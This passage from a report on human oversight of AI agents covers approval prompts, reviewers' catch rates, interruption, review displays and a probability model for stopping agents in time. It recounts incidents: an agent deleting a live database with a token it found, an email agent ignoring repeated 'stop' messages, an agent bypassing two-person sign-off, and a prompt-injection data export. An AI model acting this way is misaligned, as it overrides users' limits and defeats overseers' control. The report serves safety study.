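The 89 per cent figure needs similar care. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August test suggests that few people review so carefully, at least in a long session on someone else's code. The software developer Simon Willison (2026)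 accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but points out that the automated check still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists instructions hidden in web pages and files.

A figure between 5 and 17 per cent is therefore a reasonable starting point for a person who approves a long series of technical commands without much at stake. It doesn't apply to an engineer who sets aside an hour to review one change to a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on), which makes sense only if they review them far more carefully than the testers did.

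### Switching the prompts off

Users who have a stake in their code often avoid the prompts too. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Sixty-two per cent had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The testers' lack of a stake therefore can't be the only reason people stop reviewing. The 97 per cent approval rate also covers only the prompts that users had left on.

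Developers report the same habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every 10 seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Most said they check more carefully when a request is unexpected or asks to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges.

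Developers who carefully review their agents' code do not seem to be much more careful about approving their agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 105 of 202 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review cannot make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that deletes a file or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent against 43), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

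Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Another AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different users and different work. The comparison still shows that harmful actions get past people outside the test environment.

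On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Enterprise customers still had to opt in. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week. Users can go back to approving actions themselves, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The agent in Anthropic's browser product still asks before certain irreversible or costly actions, such as making a purchase or sharing personal data, according to the company's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

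People who use these defaults now see fewer requests, and a larger share of those requests should deserve a refusal. Alarm studies suggest that people respond better when more alarms are true, but Anthropic's August test does not show whether the same holds for approval requests, because almost every prompt its testers saw was harmless.

### Requests in plain words

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants had no professional software background and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. Each request described the action in plain words, including any recipient or amount of money.

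The 34 people who had to approve every action refused 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones and only about 6 per cent of the necessary ones. Their refusals depended on what was at stake. Seventy-nine per cent refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling. About two thirds refused to let it buy travel insurance, read their private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet. Only 12 per cent refused to let it call the airport to confirm the flight, which hardly anybody would mind. Excluding that call, they refused 68 per cent of the excessive actions.

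This is more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers, although neither group had real money or data at stake. The participants could tell from the wording of the prompts what would happen, without knowing how to program. They also answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved a refusal, so they had little time to grow tired and little reason to assume that the next request would be harmless. The experiment can't show how much each of these differences contributed. Its share of bad requests was also unrealistically high, since people would soon stop using an assistant that overstepped in 7 of 18 actions.

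For a second group of 44 people, a model filtered out harmless requests by approving 8 of the necessary actions itself. Participants judged the other 10 actions, 7 of which were excessive. They refused 53.9 per cent of the excessive actions, no more than the people who saw every request. Filtering did not make people more suspicious of the remaining requests, perhaps because nobody had told them that those were the doubtful ones. It may still help over a working day, when fatigue has time to build up.

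A third group of 35 people wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This choice put off most decisions until the prompt appeared, when people tended to say yes. The group stopped only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, and participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

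### Checking code that looks finished

Supervisors who don't approve each step can instead check the result, taking their time and with all the work in front of them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who could program in Python, most at an intermediate level.

Each participant completed two rounds of three short tasks, in which a coding agent wrote a function to a specification. In each round, one function was correct and one had a defect that made the supplied tests fail. The third had a silent defect, which broke a requirement the tests did not cover. The instructions warned that the tests checked only basic functionality. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the mistake, because the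 total should have been zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got with each one.

| Step reached | Number of silent defects |
|---|---|
| Code passed the supplied tests | 71 |
| Participant checked it in some further way | 65 |
| Participant checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
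| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two in different ways.) Hardly anyone accepted the code without checking it further. More reviews failed because the participant checked something irrelevant than for any other reason. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither was likely to expose the fault. In five cases the evidence was on the screen and the participant misread it. An organisation that records only whether a reviewer ran tests or opened the file would have counted nearly all of these reviews as done.

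The participants usually did not realize they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator of success than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 where they did not. But part of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so requiring everyone to spend 10 minutes would not necessarily raise the detection rate.

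A visible failure may briefly sharpen attention. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The groups contained 12 and 6 people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty (participants resolved 8 per cent of one and 75 per cent of another). It also isn't clear that visible failures helped at all, since participants resolved about four in ten silent defects with or without an earlier visible failure. The very low rate after a single correct task is more striking, but it comes from only six people. A seeded test should still avoid the minutes after an obvious failure, in case reviewers are unusually alert then.

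Feedback seems to have had a larger effect. Participants resolved 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent after seeing which of their first-round solutions had really worked, mostly because they targeted their checks better and read the results more accurately. Practice could account for some of the improvement, and one participant said that failing had made them suspect a trap. The first-round figure is therefore the better estimate for a reviewer with no particular reason to suspect a defect. A programme of planted defects might achieve the higher figure if reviewers learn afterwards what they missed.

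### Whether using agents wears down the reviewer

In the same experiment, beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is unsurprising, and it makes the argument of Mitchell and colleagues more worrying. They build on Bainbridge's point that unused skills fade to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and add that people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skill to judge its work.

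Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that poor reviews could affect how agents are trained. Developers often train AI models on signs of user approval. If tired or deskilled users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later reviews worse. This is another reason not to treat an approval as evidence that an action was right.

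They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they unfold, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason to expect reviewing agents' actions to be hard, but it doesn't show that reviewers' skills decline. For that claim, they rely mainly on studies of other uses of AI and on users' own accounts.

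The evidence from people reviewing agents is mixed. Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with agents made no difference to how many defects people resolved, which is slight evidence against rapid skill loss. But with 36 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the heaviest users may have been better programmers to begin with. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test happened within a single session of 50 prompts, which is too short for people to forget how to program, so fatigue or distrust explains it better than lost skill. Fewer prompts could help a tired reviewer right away, while a reviewer who has lost the skill needs regular practice without the agent.

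Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of requests to carry out a single action. This is also hard to reconcile with a general loss of judgement, because people who readily approve single actions are evidently still willing to disagree with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues' argument could still hold, since it concerns how the same person changes over months or years, which a rejection rate at one moment can't measure. But the difference between the two rates suggests that what people are asked to review already has a large effect on how they respond.

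### Reviewing plans and reviewing steps

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it arrives before the work has begun, when changing course is easy, and is usually in ordinary language. Most importantly, it concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), compared with 34 per cent who did so because it was about to run a risky command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes planning with the agent as a form of oversight in its own right, which helps to catch misunderstandings early and makes later review easier.

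But the 39 per cent figure, like the 97, doesn't measure how well reviewers catch faults. A user who rejects a plan may have spotted a danger or may just prefer a different approach, and people may ask for a plan mainly when they intend to read it. Researchers would have to plant faults in plans and count how many reviewers catch.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated lines of development in a project). The agent listed branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan to clean up old branches would have looked fine. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even experienced developers treat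 an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, so approving a plan may make them less likely to check the commands that follow.

On this evidence, people are best at reviewing infrequent requests that state a consequence they understand and care about, such as a purchase, a public post or a change in the aim of the work. They are poor at picking out one dangerous command from a long series of technical ones. They fall somewhere in between when reviewing finished code that passes its tests, where the result depends heavily on their skill and on whether they think to test the right thing.

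Some technical requests can move into the first group if the person gets something concrete to look at. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what has changed in each file, were less likely to wave through several of the riskiest types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting all its changes together. This suits changes that the user can undo. Deleting a database or sending an email needs a decision beforehand, but the user will probably miss the request if it is one of hundreds.

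An organisation that relies on approvals can test its own reviewers the way Anthropic did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known-bad items among the real requests, tracking how many the reviewers catch, and limiting how many requests one person handles in a given period. If the catch rate falls after 50 prompts, as it did among the testers, the limit should be lower than 50. The planted items also have to resemble the requests that matter, because catching an unwanted purchase doesn't show that a reviewer would notice a script that sends the company's passwords to a stranger.

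## Stopping an AI agent while it is working

When approval prompts are off, an agent acts without waiting for the user's permission. The user can still interrupt it, but has to be present, notice the dangerous step, understand it and stop the agent before the step takes effect. Seconds matter, as they do for a driver, and the agent usually doesn't send the equivalent of a takeover request.

How much harm a stop prevents depends on how quickly the harm happens. If an agent deletes 600 emails at one per second, a user who stops it after a minute saves 540 of them. But if it erases a database with a single command, stopping it a second later saves nothing.

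### How often people interrupt an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. It divides the work into turns, each of which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell to about 42.

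The user is probably still looking at the screen during a 45-second turn, but few people will watch a log for 45 minutes. Mackworth's observers, who had nothing else to do, began missing more signals within the first half-hour.

Users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening.

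That is plausible, but people who approve every action can object at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. The interruption rate would therefore rise as people switched the prompts off, even if nobody watched more closely. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Both trends are averages over all users, so the people who stopped approving each action may not be the ones who interrupt more.

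An interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether people catch dangerous moments. An interruption just after the damage counts the same as one just before it. Only 32 per cent of the interruptions Anthropic sampled were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 19 per cent because users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements.

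A falling intervention rate is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had less to correct.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases), and in 11 per cent it stopped to ask for confirmation before an action. Each question works like a takeover request, but the number of questions does not indicate how often the agent fails silently by taking a wrong step without asking.

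All these figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. More people now presumably depend on interrupting, but Anthropic's figures from that summer cover approvals and do not include a newer interruption rate.

### Why people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. They could pause the agent at any point, take some steps themselves and hand control back.

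On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps per run and the person took 1.6. On the participants' own tasks, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. At those rates, people would have taken about 500 steps over the 400 runs, but the paper's text reports 1,476 human steps, so people may have taken between a sixth and a third of all steps.

Participants stepped in when the agent made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong item or repeating the same useless action. They also stepped in when it ignored a preference or when they had never stated one. For example, people asked the agent to buy toothpaste and did not realise they cared about the brand until they saw it choose one. Participants also helped with things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs. In a few interventions, which were closer to what a safety case needs, people stopped the agent in advance to prevent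 a mistake, especially an irreversible one, and particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat.

Huq and colleagues sorted the participants into four patterns of involvement.

| Pattern | When the person steps in | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom, usually late | The person tends to keep control and finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often, fairly late | The person and the agent alternate |
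| Hands-off | Hardly ever | The agent does nearly everything |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The person hands control back |

The researchers choose how many groups the sorting method produces, and splitting 20 people into four groups gives an average of only five per group, so the groups are convenient descriptions, not established types. But as with the alarms in the simulated chemical plant, an average can hide people who almost never intervene.

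Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict the next intervention, which improved accuracy by 61 to 63 per cent over the untrained models. Users rated an agent that used these predictions 37 per cent more useful. But such a model learns when people do step in rather than when they should. If users routinely overlook some kind of error, the model will learn to predict no intervention, and the agent will carry on.

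### Whether a better display helps people find errors

People have to see that something is wrong before they can stop an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The experiments used Magentic-UI, which shows a browser agent's plan, its steps and screenshots of the pages it visits.

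In the first experiment, participants supervised three live tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had failed to find the youth price and made up an estimate, which only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, where residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

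The second experiment compared three summaries of finished runs. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, and the table covers the runs where that answer was wrong.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 427 s |
| Short text with links to the evidence | 52% | 294 s |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 s |

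Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to how hard the errors were to find. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that process but not how well the agent carried out each step.

In their third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1 per cent) with this display and 35 of 48 (72.9 per cent) with the ordinary log. The paper's breakdown implies that they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from two correct answers that they rejected when using the ordinary log.

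With the new display, people who found an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. People who wrongly accepted an answer were also more confident in it, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. A company that judged the display by speed and how confident its users felt would conclude that it had improved supervision.

These people were reviewing a finished run. A browser agent as fast as the one in the study by Huq and colleagues takes a step about every 13 seconds, so it would take 17 more steps in 230 seconds. Someone supervising it live would often find the error much too late. But a guessed ticket price is a subtle mistake, and a stream of deletions should be easier to spot.

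### Incidents in which stopping failed

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 incidents from two public collections of reported AI failures. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect, and 54 of those involved a system that was leading the task. In 42 incidents, someone tried and failed to stop the system, override it or get a human to take over. Only 17 of those involved a system that was leading the task, and most of the others were cases such as a chatbot that kept making sexual advances after the user had objected.

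The 60 incidents don't show that people lack time to intervene in 9 per cent of failures, because nobody reports the runs that went well, and an engineer who halts an agent just before it deletes something rarely makes the news. The count is also incomplete, even for the two collections. Wang and colleagues checked 280 entries that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that they missed more than 200 altogether. The incidents can still show how a stop fails, and two of them are well documented.

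### A database deleted in nine seconds

Jer Crane runs PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. He writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that on Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test version of its systems. The agent met a problem with a password or key and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data.

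The agent needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it also allowed deletions. The agent then sent one request that deleted the live database and the backups in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time. His own post doesn't mention this, and monitoring would hardly have helped him. Halting the agent would probably not have cancelled a request that Railway's computers had already received. If so, he could only have stopped the command between its appearing on the screen and the agent sending it, which may have been much less than nine seconds. Most drivers can respond to a takeover request within nine seconds, but Crane had no signal that this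 command was different from the ones before it.

The newest backup that Crane could use was three months old, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that, according to both companies, the data was eventually recovered. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

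Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the token creation process didn't make this option obvious. A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to stop the agent.

### A mailbox agent that kept going

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to look through her email. According to the posts that Willison reproduced, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

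Her real inbox was much larger. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent's software replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary left out Yue's instruction to wait, and the agent started clearing the inbox.

Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands throughout. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

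Yue noticed the problem, understood it, decided to intervene and acted, all within about a minute. The intervention failed because typing "stop" had no effect, not because of any lapse in her attention.

How much she lost is unclear. Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete them. The commands in the screenshot refer to moving messages to the trash, from which people can often restore them.

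### Pausing before irreversible steps

One way to avoid such races is to make the agent wait for approval before actions that cannot be undone. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. An agent that paused only for those would ask about 8 times in 1,000 actions, few enough for a person to read each request properly.

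Deciding which steps count is harder. Anthropic had an AI model judge each action from its context, and the context can mislead. When Crane asked the Cursor agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but if this one is right, a rule to pause before deleting live data would not have made it pause. The agent's instructions already included a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

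The system that carries out the deletion should therefore enforce the pause. Crane proposes a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent to the owner by text message. The person's approval also has to come from an account that the agent can't use. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent, Kiro, that inherited an engineer's access rights and so bypassed a rule requiring two people to sign off. Kiro took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

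### Delaying an action so that someone can undo it

Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the channel that software uses to send it commands, did not. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The system now keeps the data until the scheduled deletion, and Railway also delays deleting the backups.

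This raises the time budget from a few seconds to two days, so the supervisor's reaction time hardly matters, much as it matters less in a car that can stop itself. Someone still has to notice the deletion within the 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes because his customers' businesses depended on the data. If an agent deleted an archive that people open twice a year, the 48 hours would probably pass before anyone noticed.

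An undo feature also has to work for every way the agent can carry out an action. Wang and colleagues describe a user who wanted Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files. The agent instead deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Some actions cannot be undone, so delaying them is the only protection. In another of the incidents, an attacker tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. Holding the export for an hour would have given staff a chance to cancel it.

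### A stop that works outside the conversation

The agent apparently received Yue's messages as more text to interpret. OpenClaw's documentation now lists phrases that abort a running task when the user sends one as a whole message, including all three that she typed. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the command "/stop" also clears any queued work and stops other agents that the first one has started.

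A list of stop phrases is unreliable because a frightened user may type something that isn't on it, such as "no, leave those alone". A button is better if it acts directly on the software running the agent, rather than sending the model a message to interpret. It should also work from wherever the person is likely to be. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, people who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction. One man could not silence his Alexa speaker from his phone at 2 am, and it kept playing until the police entered his flat and unplugged it.

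Withdrawing the agent's access to accounts and files is a useful second control because it blocks further actions even if the program is still running. Neither control can recall a request that another company's computers have already accepted. A test of the stop should therefore measure the time from pressing the button until the last action takes effect. The test should also use a task of realistic size, since Yue's small inbox never triggered the compaction that caused the trouble.

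### What a stopped task leaves behind

Over-intervention can do harm as well as waste time. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. If the user stops it halfway, each database holds 5,000 records, and any program that reads only one of them will miss half the customers. Letting the agent finish might have done less harm.

The agent can avoid this by working on a copy and switching to it only at the end. Railway has a similar feature called staged changes, where the user reviews a batch of modifications and none takes effect until the user deploys them. Stopping the agent before the switch or deployment leaves the live system unchanged. If the agent can't work on a copy, it needs to record every completed step so that a person can finish the job or reverse it.

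Even a successful reversal may undo only some of the agent's effects. Before Railway recovered the data, Crane had restored the three-month-old backup. This left his newest customers without PocketOS accounts while the payment company Stripe was still billing them, and he expected the reconciliation to take weeks. At an Australian telecoms company, an automated system kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not recall the technicians already on the road.

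Participants in the Magentic-UI experiments wanted to go back to the step where an error occurred, change it and let the agent continue from there. If stopping the agent means losing an hour of good work, a supervisor who is only half sure that something is wrong will be tempted to wait. Saving the agent's progress at regular points reduces the work lost to a needless stop, and probably makes people more willing to stop the agent when they are in doubt.

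## Estimating the chance that a person stops an agent in time

Saving an agent's progress may make people more willing to stop it, but a safety case also needs an estimate of how often they would succeed. A common shortcut is to assume that a person who is shown a dangerous action will always stop it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) calls this imagined reviewer "a perfect, infinitely-available oracle", meaning someone who is always present, alert and fast. Under that assumption, every design looks equally safe because the person catches every dangerous action.

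*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes how the assumption failed in Poland. From 2014 to 2019, the public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser who saw that a category was wrong might therefore have left it unchanged.

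### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

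Article 14 does not say how many errors the person must catch or how quickly they must act. A company could give someone a stop button and good training without knowing whether that person would use the button in time. Gaube and colleagues propose a stricter test that judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Applying that test requires estimating how likely the person is to stop the agent in time, as this section does.

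The person's task is also harder because the law directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these safeguards, which include risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. The errors that get past these safeguards may well be the hardest for people to see.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems are used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that EU safety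 law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that only edits code usually would not.

### A chain of five probabilities

The six steps of an intervention can be reduced to five probabilities, which multiply to give the chance that a person stops a dangerous action in time:

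P(stopped in time) = flagged × present × judged rightly × in time × stop works

| Step | What must happen | Assumed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | A prompt or warning draws attention to the action | 0.9 |
| Present | Someone is there to see it | 0.5 |
| Judged rightly | The person recognises the danger and decides to stop it | 0.4 |
| In time | The person acts within the time budget | Depends on the design |
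| Stop works | The stop takes effect before the harm | 0.95 |

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. "Judged rightly" includes being willing and allowed to act, so the Polish advisers who recognised an error but did not dare to correct it would count as failures at this step.

The values in the table are assumptions that illustrate the calculation. The value for presence is a guess, but there is good reason not to set it near 1. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

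Nuclear safety analysts already use a similar calculation. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, set out a method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It divides a human action into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, and adds coordination where several teams are involved. The NRC method then combines the probability of a mental or physical error, Pc, with the probability of running out of time, Pt:

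P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

The person succeeds only by avoiding both kinds of failure, so the chance of success is (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). The chain for agents has the same structure but also includes the chance that nobody is there, which matters less in a control room with a permanent crew.

### Three designs compared

The chance of acting in time depends on how response times are distributed. Suppose they are lognormal, with a median of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.8 in their natural logarithm. Then 5 per cent of responses take longer than 75 seconds. The share that arrive within b seconds is Φ((ln b − ln 20)/0.8), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z.

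In the first design, the agent acts without asking and the harm is complete after nine seconds, as when Cursor deleted the PocketOS database. About 16 per cent of responses would be fast enough. In the second, the system holds the action for 60 seconds so that anyone watching can cancel it, and 92 per cent of responses would be fast enough. In the third, the agent waits indefinitely for an answer.

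| Design | Calculation | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Harm complete in 9 seconds | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.95 | About 3% |
| Action delayed by 60 seconds | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.92 × 0.95 | About 16% |
| Agent waits for an answer | 0.9 × 0.4 | 36% |

The estimate for the waiting agent uses only two of the five probabilities. If the person is away, the agent waits until they return, and the person can refuse without a stop button because the agent has not yet sent the command. But this design still lets through 64 per cent of the dangerous actions, since one in ten never triggers a prompt and the person wrongly approves six in ten of the rest.

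The assumption that people judge 40 per cent of dangerous actions correctly is optimistic compared with Anthropic's test, in which paid testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. At that rate, people would stop about 12 per cent of the waiting agent's dangerous actions, down from 36 per cent. They would stop about 5 per cent with the 60-second delay and about 1 per cent with the nine-second design.

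Catch rates from other tests would give much higher estimates. Yan's participants, who read requests in plain words, refused 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones, which would raise the estimate for the waiting agent to 54 per cent. In an online game about approving agents' commands, players missed about one threat in three over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which would raise it to about 60 per cent. A developer's game is a weak source for a safety case, and its players were presumably looking for threats from the start. Still, the estimate for one design ranges from 12 to 60 per cent depending on the source of the catch rate, so most of the effort in defending such an estimate should go into justifying that rate.

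For the other two designs, the most useful improvement is different. The next table shows what would happen if one step never failed and the others kept their assumed values.

| Design | As assumed | Someone always present | Danger always judged rightly | Response always in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 3% | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| 60-second delay | 16% | 31% | 39% | 17% |
| Waits for an answer | 36% | 36% | 90% | 36% |

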